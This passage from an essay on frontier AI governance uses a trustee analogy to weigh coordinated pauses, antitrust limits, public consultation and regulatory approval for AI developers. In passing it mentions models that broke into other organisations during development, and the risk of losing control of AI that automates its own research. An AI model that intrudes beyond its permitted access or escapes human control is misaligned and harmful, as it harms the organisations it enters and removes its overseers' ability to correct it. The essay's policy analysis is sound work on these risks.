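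These estimates weaken the first step of the replacement argument when the replacement is Chinese, because a follower that depends on the leader can't fully replace it. They also suggest that part of the risk an American company adds comes from its releases helping everyone behind it. The company can reduce that help without slowing down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new protections, such as hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

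But the writer's estimates assume that the whole American industry slows. If Anthropic stopped alone, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's and Google's models instead. The estimates are also weakest for coding, where China appears to have learned most from the leaders and is closest to them, because a follower can copy a model's visible actions and check the results by running the code. Coding is also the skill that lets a model help build its successor.

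### When a duty takes more than one company

Suppose the boiler under the sisters' flats also heats the building next door, and turning off the gas takes two keys, one held by their trustee and one by the neighbour. The trustee can't make the building safe alone, but she still seems to owe the sisters more than a letter about it. She has to ask the neighbour to bring his key and, if he refuses, try the gas company or a court. Meanwhile she should do what she can by herself, such as fitting an alarm.

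Even where the replacement argument is sound, it excuses a developer only from stopping alone, because the excuse depends on the other companies continuing. Each of those companies can give the same excuse. If they would all prefer to slow down together, each has a reason to find out whether the others share that preference.

Many people at frontier AI companies say they would like at least to be able to slow down. In July 2026 staff at these companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical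 and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. When other developers argue that rivals would continue if they paused, they are partly predicting what these people would do. The statement doesn't commit any of them to slow down, or to say when they would. In a comment that asks more of the signatories than the statement does, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

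In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. In his view, researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, so even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By pacing he means taking enough time to make models safe, and he says explicitly that he doesn't mean halting training.

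In November he called stopping or pausing AI development both "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find out. The LessWrong essay similarly argues that anyone who says a company should shut down later but not now ought to be able to name the conditions for doing so.

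A trustee's duties also depend on whether a pause is infeasible or undesirable. If a pause is desirable but infeasible because others would carry on, an agreement could solve that, and a trustee should be seeking one. If a pause would be undesirable even with everybody taking part, the behaviour of rivals isn't the real reason for continuing. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to make clear which he believes by saying whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

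A company could go further than publishing an essay by promising to stop if named competitors also stop, and by specifying the measures it would accept and the checks it would need. It would lose little if they refused, so a company that believes in a joint pause seems to have no good excuse for not making the offer. The company would also have to remain able to keep its promise, which is harder with non-cancellable contracts for computing power like those Anthropic has signed.

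Critics suspect the motives of leading developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposals to the familiar business tactic of accepting a burden and then asking the state to impose it on competitors. Both objections are reasons for a developer to seek an agreement whose terms it doesn't write, as a trustee with a stake in a sale would let someone else set the price. Neither shows that a slowdown would be unwise.

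### Pausing together

The most detailed design for a joint pause predates all this. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities:

1. Developers, or outside testers, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses training and deployment of that model and of similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their similar models too.
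4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released, which they can do only if they haven't published the weights. They would stop publishing related research, so that nobody outside the scheme could use it to build the same kind of model. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, public pressure is the only sanction. In the others, developers sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and accept its findings, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that a company should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

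The scheme avoids many of the problems that make ordinary warnings fail, because the warning goes to the few organisations that can act on it, and they have already agreed what they will do when they receive it. Disclosure is one step in the scheme and has little effect without the others.

The scheme's weak points are the trigger for a pause and the word "similar". Alaga and Schuett define neither, though they say the threshold should be high because a pause is so intrusive. If the scheme had been in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, other developers would have had to pause similar models. Anthropic might have argued that its Mythos models were safe because only approved users had them, or that they were not similar enough to Astra. Developers would also have a reason to avoid tests that could stop their own work,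 which is why Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower channels or an outside body with powers to investigate.

### What antitrust law allows

Alaga and Schuett considered antitrust law the hardest legal obstacle to their scheme. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a promise among rivals to build better models more slowly resembles such an agreement. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that the law might prevent it. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei's September essay asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits.

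Nine days after that essay, the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a proposed class action by people who pay for the companies' chatbots. They claim that an agreement to slow down, which they date to the July statement, would make their subscriptions worth less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the four plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but object to private agreements as a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. They may never prove that an agreement exists, but the suit shows that a public call for joint restraint can expose competitors to antitrust litigation.

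Officials have mostly doubted that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, has offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. He mentioned an official 2014 policy on sharing technical information about cyber threats. That policy would probably cover telling a competitor about a dangerous weakness, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development.

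Lawyers disagree about whether competition law would allow a joint slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports the view of David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have made their position harder by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on common safety procedures and let slower releases follow. In a related case, European regulators fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. Competition law can therefore punish companies for agreeing to be less careful, which is the opposite of what a safety slowdown is meant to do.

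Doubts about antitrust law give a company with a trustee's duties less of an excuse than they seem to. The Sherman Act's ban applies to agreements, so it doesn't stop a company from delaying a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November. The Supreme Court has also held since the 1960s that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition among them. Companies worried about a secret bargain can therefore ask for a law publicly. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks without one. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

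## Consulting the people who would be endangered

Companies would make any agreement to slow AI down, perhaps with officials present, and the people whose lives were at stake would probably read about it afterwards.

Suppose the sisters' trustee plans to replace the boiler in January. She could inform them by letter. If she asks them first, the younger sister may reply that her baby is due that month, which a plumber would not have known. The trustee can then do the work in the autumn instead. Consultation gives the trustee information early enough to change her decision, but she still makes it. If she needed the younger sister's consent, the sister could prevent the January work by refusing.

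A developer can publish a thorough system card without consulting anyone. Whether it owes people more than disclosure depends partly on whether exposing them to a risk wrongs them even if no harm results.

### Whether a risk alone wrongs anyone

Someone loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her, but it is hard to say what she lost.

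Philosophers whose work Steigleder cites disagree about this. David McCarthy argues that we have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on us, so on his view the gunman violated the sleeper's right. Stephen Perry denies that a risk is itself a harm. On his view the gunman was reckless, but the sleeper's life went as it would have gone anyway. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk takes away safe options. A path with a hidden trap is no longer a safe way home, even for a walker who misses the trap.

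If Perry is right, asking people before a release is mainly a way to make a better decision. But if McCarthy or Oberdiek is right, the people exposed have a complaint of their own, even if the outcome is safe.

Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what could override it. He thinks it matters who imposes the risk on whom. Risking my own life to get rich is different from risking yours. He observes that defenders of nuclear power stress how small the risks are, while opponents question whether it is acceptable to risk a calamity at all. People who argue about AI often miss each other's point in the same way.

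### Why nobody can ask for everyone's consent

In medicine, the informed consent requirement gives "a single non-expert" a veto, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. That works because a treatment usually affects one patient. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and other technology.

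If everyone exposed to a risk had a veto, the problem of paralysis would return. I could stop you heating your house with coal, you could stop me driving, and we would have what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". With frontier AI, one refusal among eight billion people would block a release. But delay has risks too, so a patient waiting for a cure could veto the delay. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson concludes that attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to groups affected by engineering, land use or business have failed.

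One alternative is to ask what people would agree to if they chose rationally and fairly. Hansson objects that people in such a situation would not all follow the same rule for choosing under risk, since some are more cautious than others. A company that relied on hypothetical consent could also imagine a public as willing to take risks as the company is.

Hansson prefers a fair exchange of risks. He rejects the ordinary rule that total benefits must exceed total risks, because it lets one person's gain offset another's danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model exposes each of 10 million people to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but gives the 100,000 of them who have a fatal disease an extra 5% chance of survival. It would be expected to save 5,000 patients and kill 1,000 people, so it would easily pass the ordinary rule. But 990 of those deaths would be among the 9.9 million people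 without the disease.

Requiring each person's benefit to exceed her own risk would go too far the other way and bring back the paralysis. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. I may expose you to the risk of my driving if you may expose me to the risk of yours, and you may live near the factory that makes my goods while I live near the one that makes yours. The whole system of risks must work to each person's advantage.

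He also requires that each person get a fair share of the advantages, because a society could otherwise give its poorest workers all the dangerous jobs and still leave them slightly better off than they would be outside it.

The healthy people in the example might pass this test. If anyone could develop the disease, and each person had a 1% chance of it, the model would give each of them a 0.05% better chance of survival in exchange for a 0.01% risk of death. That holds only if they could get the treatment. Someone who couldn't afford it, or who lived in a country where the company doesn't operate, would bear the risk without the benefit.

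T. M. Scanlon's moral theory leads to a similar demand. He thinks an act is wrong if it violates any principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so a developer has to be able to justify its decision to each person it endangers. Neither Scanlon nor Hansson gives people a veto. But a developer that has never asked anyone is poorly placed to know what people could reasonably reject, which is the best argument for a duty to consult.

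Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests starting by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, since one person can hold all three roles. A frontier developer's directors do, but most of the people its models could endanger have no part in the decision, and some will see little benefit.

### Patients who cannot be asked

A paramedic can't ask an unconscious man with a head injury whether he wants to join a trial. But without trials, doctors can't tell which emergency treatments work. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, says some standard emergency treatments proved ineffective or even harmful once researchers tested them properly.

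Since 1996 a federal rule has allowed some of these trials to go ahead without consent. Under eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and there must be no time to reach somebody who could consent for them. The trial must also offer the patients themselves a prospect of direct benefit. An institutional review board, a committee that approves research on people, has to confirm all this, and the plan must include these further protections:

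1. Consultation with representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come.
2. Public disclosure to those communities, before the trial, of its plans, risks and expected benefits.
3. Public disclosure of the results afterwards.
4. An independent committee to monitor the data.
5. An attempt, if time allows, to ask a relative whether he or she objects.

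The rule requires disclosure twice and treats consultation as a separate duty. When people asked in 1996 whether a community could veto a trial, the FDA answered in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* that the board must listen and then decide whether to modify, approve or disapprove the trial. The board might, for instance, try to exclude a group that objected. The agency also rejected the suggestion that putting a member of the public on the board would be enough consultation.

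Some companies complained about having to reveal confidential information. The FDA replied that they have to do so only if they want to skip consent, and that the community should then get the same information that patients would normally get. An AI developer that can't ask for consent could reasonably accept the same terms.

In other places the FDA was lenient. If few people come to a meeting, a board may invite particular representatives to another one or decide that the community doesn't object, even though low attendance is poor evidence of agreement.

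Some universities describe the process in stronger terms. UT Health San Antonio tells researchers that approval in principle means the board will probably approve a trial "when and if" consultation shows a positive consensus. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* says that with consultation and disclosure the community in essence "consents". That overstates the community's role, since the federal rule doesn't give it the final decision.

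If the board refuses a trial, it must explain its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must pass them to the FDA and to any other board reviewing a substantially equivalent trial. A sponsor therefore can't take a rejected plan to another city without disclosing the refusal. AI developers have no similar duty to tell one another, or the public, that an outside reviewer has objected to a model.

The comparison with AI is weakest on direct benefit, because a trial must offer the people it puts at risk a prospect of benefiting directly. Some trials have also let people opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet.

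### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In February 1976 Harvard placed a classified notice in the *Cambridge Chronicle* about a public meeting on its plan to "renovate" laboratory space for research on animal cells, tumours and viruses. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA and that few people came. The meeting met a legal requirement, but most of the city still didn't know what Harvard was planning.

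A newspaper story in June changed that. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, held packed hearings, and in July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. The moratorium covered experiments that needed the two highest levels of laboratory containment, P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It was separate from the scientists' own moratorium, which had ended the year before.

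The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two designs. He thought a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral members would spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because they were the people who disagreed and it would be hard to find any without fixed views. He appointed nine residents instead, none of whom did research in the field. They included a nun who helped run a hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a former councillor, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who later chaired the board. Sheldon Krimsky, a science policy academic at Tufts, was also a member. Joseph Dalton, however, counted eight members when he reported the result for the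 student newspaper.

The board could hire consultants, request reports from the Harvard and MIT safety committees, and see the laboratory designs. It heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Members called themselves a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", Scheffler writes. But they didn't wait for certainty about everything. *One city's concern*, a newspaper account from the time, reports that they thought neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known.

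The board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under tighter rules than the national ones. The most important added rule required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton quotes Hayes as saying this added "one more caution" at little trouble to the researcher. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the precautions strict enough for P4 work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed it, said the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself".

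In February 1977 the council voted nine to none to put the recommendations into an ordinance. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned anything more hazardous than P3 work with the weakened bacteria. Laboratories had to train their staff, put a community representative on their safety committees and report unusual illnesses among workers. The city could fine a violator $200 a day and close the laboratory. A permanent committee would review proposals and visit sites.

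The city had followed its board, and the universities now had to comply. The wait had little effect on Harvard, whose new laboratories weren't finished, but MIT had to leave some that were ready idle. Scheffler describes a later failure at Biogen, a biotechnology company, where a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in 1982. The company's president sampled water from nearby sewers and answered city officials' questions.

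The council could have said no, and the mayor proposed a total ban even after the board reported. When the ban failed, he voted for the ordinance but filed a protest against it. Another councillor, Barbara Ackermann, argued that a city ban couldn't stop the work. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, she said scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. She had a point, which was the replacement argument again. But local rules spread, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own. Scheffler finds that companies came to value these rules because they made public opposition more predictable.

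The board treated the philosophical questions about genetic engineering as outside its charge, and George Church, a geneticist who worked on the research at the time, says the debate ignored deliberate misuse. A consultation about accidents can leave out such concerns, because people will mostly discuss what they were asked about.

### What AI companies and governments have tried

AI companies have asked the public for advice several times, mostly about how a chatbot should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a model. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained a research version of its model on the resulting rules, about half of which overlapped with those it already used, and found the model less biased on a test of social stereotypes. The exercise had a small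 effect on a commercial product, Claude 3, when Anthropic added a principle on disability to its rules.

| Organiser and year | Who took part | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should answer and treat users |
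| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 randomly chosen residents, over three weekends | What Europe should do about AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Which of several chatbot answers was best |

OpenAI compared its participants' choices with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The choices mostly matched the rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others. This was a modest form of consultation, because people's answers changed a document that shapes the product.

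None of the companies asked participants whether it should train or release a model. In 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic input, but said the results would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being. The Belgian residents could discuss anything about AI, but they were advising governments that couldn't stop an American company from releasing a model.

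Opinion polls have addressed the danger more directly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't be developed at all. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute's wording may have influenced the results, and respondents hadn't spent hours hearing both sides as the Cambridge board had. Even so, a trustee who saw figures like these would want to consult people more carefully before going ahead. The companies that have since tested, delayed and released models seem to have treated such results as a political matter, not as the views of people who might be entitled to a say.

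### Objections to consulting

Consultation, unlike consent, doesn't require all eight billion people to take part. A random sample of 1,000 can estimate what a population thinks to within about three percentage points, and a panel the size of Belgium's can spend weeks on the details. A worldwide panel would be harder to organise, and it ought to include people who would gain most, such as the seriously ill, as well as people in countries that would get little. The problem of scale came up in Cambridge too. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biosafety committee, said that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world", but the people living closest still asked useful questions.

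Nobody can consult future people. Trust law partly addresses this by letting a court appoint a guardian to speak for beneficiaries who haven't been born. A panel could similarly assign one member to argue for later generations. That member would have to guess what those generations would want, but some guesses are safe. People born in 2080 will care much more about whether humanity lost control of AI in 2027 than about whether a product came out in March or June.

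The objection that AI risk is too technical for laypeople is weaker than it sounds. In slides published by KTH, a Stockholm university, Hansson lists as a myth the belief that experts, rather than laypeople, should make decisions about risk. The Cambridge board learned enough in a few months to add a precaution that an expert thought more than adequate. A panel on AI would need to know what the model can do, how sure the testers are, which safeguards failed and who disagrees, but not the details that are too dangerous to publish. Members could see the more sensitive results under a duty of confidence.

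Speed is a more serious problem. Sullivan's board was supposed to take two months and took more than four, while OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month after its first warning. Under the emergency research rule, researchers consult the community about the plan before any particular patient arrives. A developer could save time in the same way by consulting on its safety framework in advance, asking what level of danger should stop a release and who should get early access. It could then bring the same panel back for a few days when the test results came in. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would leave enough time for that.

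Token consultation may do more harm than none. A company that chooses the participants, writes the questions and pays for the event can present almost any outcome as public support. During the Cambridge moratorium, researchers set up street counters and took council members round their laboratories. That may have been honest persuasion, but it wasn't consultation, because nothing the visitors said would have changed the researchers' plans. Like the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, a developer might also feel freer to take risks after a well-attended workshop.

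### The least that would count

The driver in Häggström's taxi did ask his passengers whether to jump the gap, and they could say no. A developer would need to do at least the following before it could claim to have consulted the people it might endanger:

1. Ask while the decision is still open, before it has published the weights, announced a release date or signed contracts that make stopping ruinous.
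2. Let somebody independent choose the participants and frame the questions, including whether to go ahead at all.
3. Give participants the findings that matter, the unflattering ones too, and let them question critics and choose their own experts.
4. Say beforehand what kind of answer would change its plans, and afterwards reply publicly to each recommendation.
5. Let an outside body check that it kept any conditions it accepted.

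Sullivan's board met most of these conditions, and its advice could lead to a ban because an elected council was ready to act on it. A company that convened its own panel would have to bind itself, for example by promising not to release a model if two-thirds of the members objected, unless an independent reviewer approved the release.

Without such a promise, the developer could listen, disagree and go ahead, much as a review board can approve a trial that some residents oppose. The developer would still satisfy a duty to consult if it had seriously considered stopping. But it could no longer claim that the public had no objection, and it would owe objectors an explanation of why they were wrong.

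## Handing the decision to public authorities

Even a well-run panel would get its power from the company that convened it. A developer could instead give the decision about a model to a public body with the power to refuse.

### Judging one's own case

In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside a decree that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company, because he owned shares in it. Nobody thought the shares had influenced him. But the Lords applied the maxim that nobody may judge his own case, since the losing side can't know whether a judge ignored his own money and shouldn't have to trust that he did.

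A developer deciding whether its own model is safe enough to sell has a far larger stake than Cottenham had. Its staff may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell whether they judged carefully or reached the conclusion that suited the company, and the staff may not be able to tell either.

The maxim supports a narrow duty, under which a developer needs somebody else's judgement mainly when it wants to go ahead with a model. If Cottenham had ruled against the canal company, its opponents would have had nothing to complain about. Similarly, a developer that thinks its model is too dangerous can hold it back without asking anyone.

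William Saunders, who wrote *Principles for the AGI Race*, spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing to control AI smarter than people, and resigned after losing trust in its leaders. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a human can.) His first principle is that anyone making a decision that could lead to disaster should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority circumstances allow. The Manhattan Project did this badly because it built the first atomic bombs while most of Congress didn't know it existed.

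When a danger threatens the whole world, Saunders would ideally involve people outside the United States, and the public as well as governments. He accepts that a wider process may sometimes take too long or give information to an enemy. But he wants a company that cites secrecy to show a specific threat, and he points out that it can ask about hypothetical situations before they arise. At the very least, he thinks people without a conflict of interest must take part in the decision. He sees a conflict not only in owning shares but also in having spent years building something and trying to make it safe, because that makes it hard to think critically about how it might go wrong. On that view, a company's safety team shouldn't make the final decision either.

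Saunders saw the problem when OpenAI was drafting its safety framework. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew had reached the Critical level. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to, and it did. But the chief executive could still overrule the internal safety advisory group, and the framework didn't make clear what role, if any, outsiders would have.

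### Asking a court for directions

The Restatement (Third) of Trusts allows a trustee to ask a court for directions when there is reasonable doubt about her powers or duties. She might do so if repairing the boiler would use up nearly all the sisters' money, while selling the flats would force them out of their home. However, courts generally won't make everyday business choices for her.

*Public Trustee v Cooper* (2001), an English case, sets out what a trustee considering a sale can ask a court to do. If she isn't sure the trust allows the sale, the court can interpret its terms. If she knows she may sell and has decided to, she can ask the court to approve the decision because it is momentous. The judge then checks that she decided honestly, that a reasonable trustee could have reached the same decision, and that no conflict of interest spoiled it. She can also surrender the decision to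 the court if she has a good reason, such as a deadlock between trustees or a conflict of interest. A developer that expects to profit from a release has such a conflict.

Directions can also protect the trustee. Section 63 of the New South Wales Trustee Act 1925 treats a trustee who follows the court's advice as having discharged her duty on the question she asked, unless she obtained the advice through fraud, wilful concealment or misrepresentation. She discharges the duty partly by telling somebody, but this doesn't show that disclosure is enough, because she has to tell a body that can forbid what she proposes, and then do what it directs.

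The sisters could normally argue against the trustee in court. Her other duties continue until the hearing, so she can't keep running a leaking boiler just because a judge will soon decide about it.

An AI developer could do something similar by taking a specific proposal, such as a release to all customers in March, to a public authority. It would hand over its test results, including the bad ones, and any written objections from staff. An independent advocate would argue for the people at risk. The developer would wait for the decision and obey it, and would return to the authority if it later learned something that might have changed the decision.

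It is harder to say how much protection the developer should get in return. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they complied with regulation. American law already treats some drug companies this way. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label didn't protect the manufacturer from a claim by a patient who had lost part of her arm and said the warning was too weak. This is stricter than the rule for trustees, and it seems fair because the sisters could put their case to the judge before he decided, while someone injured by a model probably never knew that an agency was considering the model.

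### Who could refuse in December 2026

The European Commission has the clearest power to refuse. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 let it demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, it can request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. Although the act calls this a request, a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

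The Commission can therefore stop a model in Europe, but it doesn't approve models in advance, so a company may release one before the Commission objects. The act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations. The act also can't stop an American company from selling the model elsewhere.

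The United States has no similar statute. In August the White House briefed leading developers on a framework for voluntarily submitting new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, criticised the White House for planning to keep the framework secret. Without the text, the public can't tell what test officials apply or what happens if a model fails it.

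The government has other ways to press a company. In June, for example, it limited access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Congress has passed no law for frontier models that sets out when officials may do this or how a company can appeal.

Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to press reports, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei has praised it for encouraging companies to admit embedded evaluators. But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

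The audits that Illinois's SB 315 will require can reveal that a company has broken its own safety framework, which the company might never admit in its own report. But a company doesn't need a favorable audit before it can release a model.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demand documents, run tests, require changes, impose fines | Yes, within the EU |
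| US federal vetting | Examine models that companies volunteer | No, since companies can skip it |
| White House accord | Audit companies that choose to take part | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Audit the company | Not through the audit |

A worried developer could find an authority with the power to refuse the sale of a model in Europe, but not one with the power to refuse the start of a training run in California.

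### What the developers propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why he no longer thought transparency laws were enough. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law written then could have burdened companies without preventing much harm. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, to gather evidence for better laws later. By June 2026, he thought Claude Mythos Preview had supplied enough of that evidence.

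He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. He added that more aggressive rules might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

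His essay of 30 November went further. It sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI:

1. Developers must assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test and audit the models. If a risk is unacceptable, the government can block release, internal use or training through a defined procedure.
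3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model must wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. The government can block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

In June he had asked for public authorities to have power over release. The November version also covers what happens inside the company, where several of the year's worst failures began. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so that a weak federal law wouldn't override a stronger one from Illinois.

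Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give keeping people in control as a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their two principles, that the limits should change as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should show they have enough safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

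The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would use it alongside other tests and publish its own scores over time. Perplexity is appealing because companies can compare their scores. But later training or better tools can make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so the other tests would have to detect much of the added danger.

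*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which the AI companies would agree on these limits. Altman also wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, which gives society the final say without explaining how it would decide. He has held a version of this view since at least 2017, when, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, he said OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". In 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted people to set the limits democratically, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They also proposed an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect developers and restrict deployment.

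In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a related proposal for an international research centre to carry out the last stages of building AGI, an institute like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects, and a wider body in which many countries would decide how to use the technology.

A bill from members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders would leave less to anyone's discretion. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

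| Proposal | Who could say no | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | The government, after an outside assessment | Release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The government, through a defined procedure | Training, internal use and release |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Developers, under standards they share | Passing a capability threshold |
| Hassabis, 2025 | International bodies | Unsafe projects |
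| Casar and Sanders, 2026 | Congress, in advance | Any superintelligent AI |

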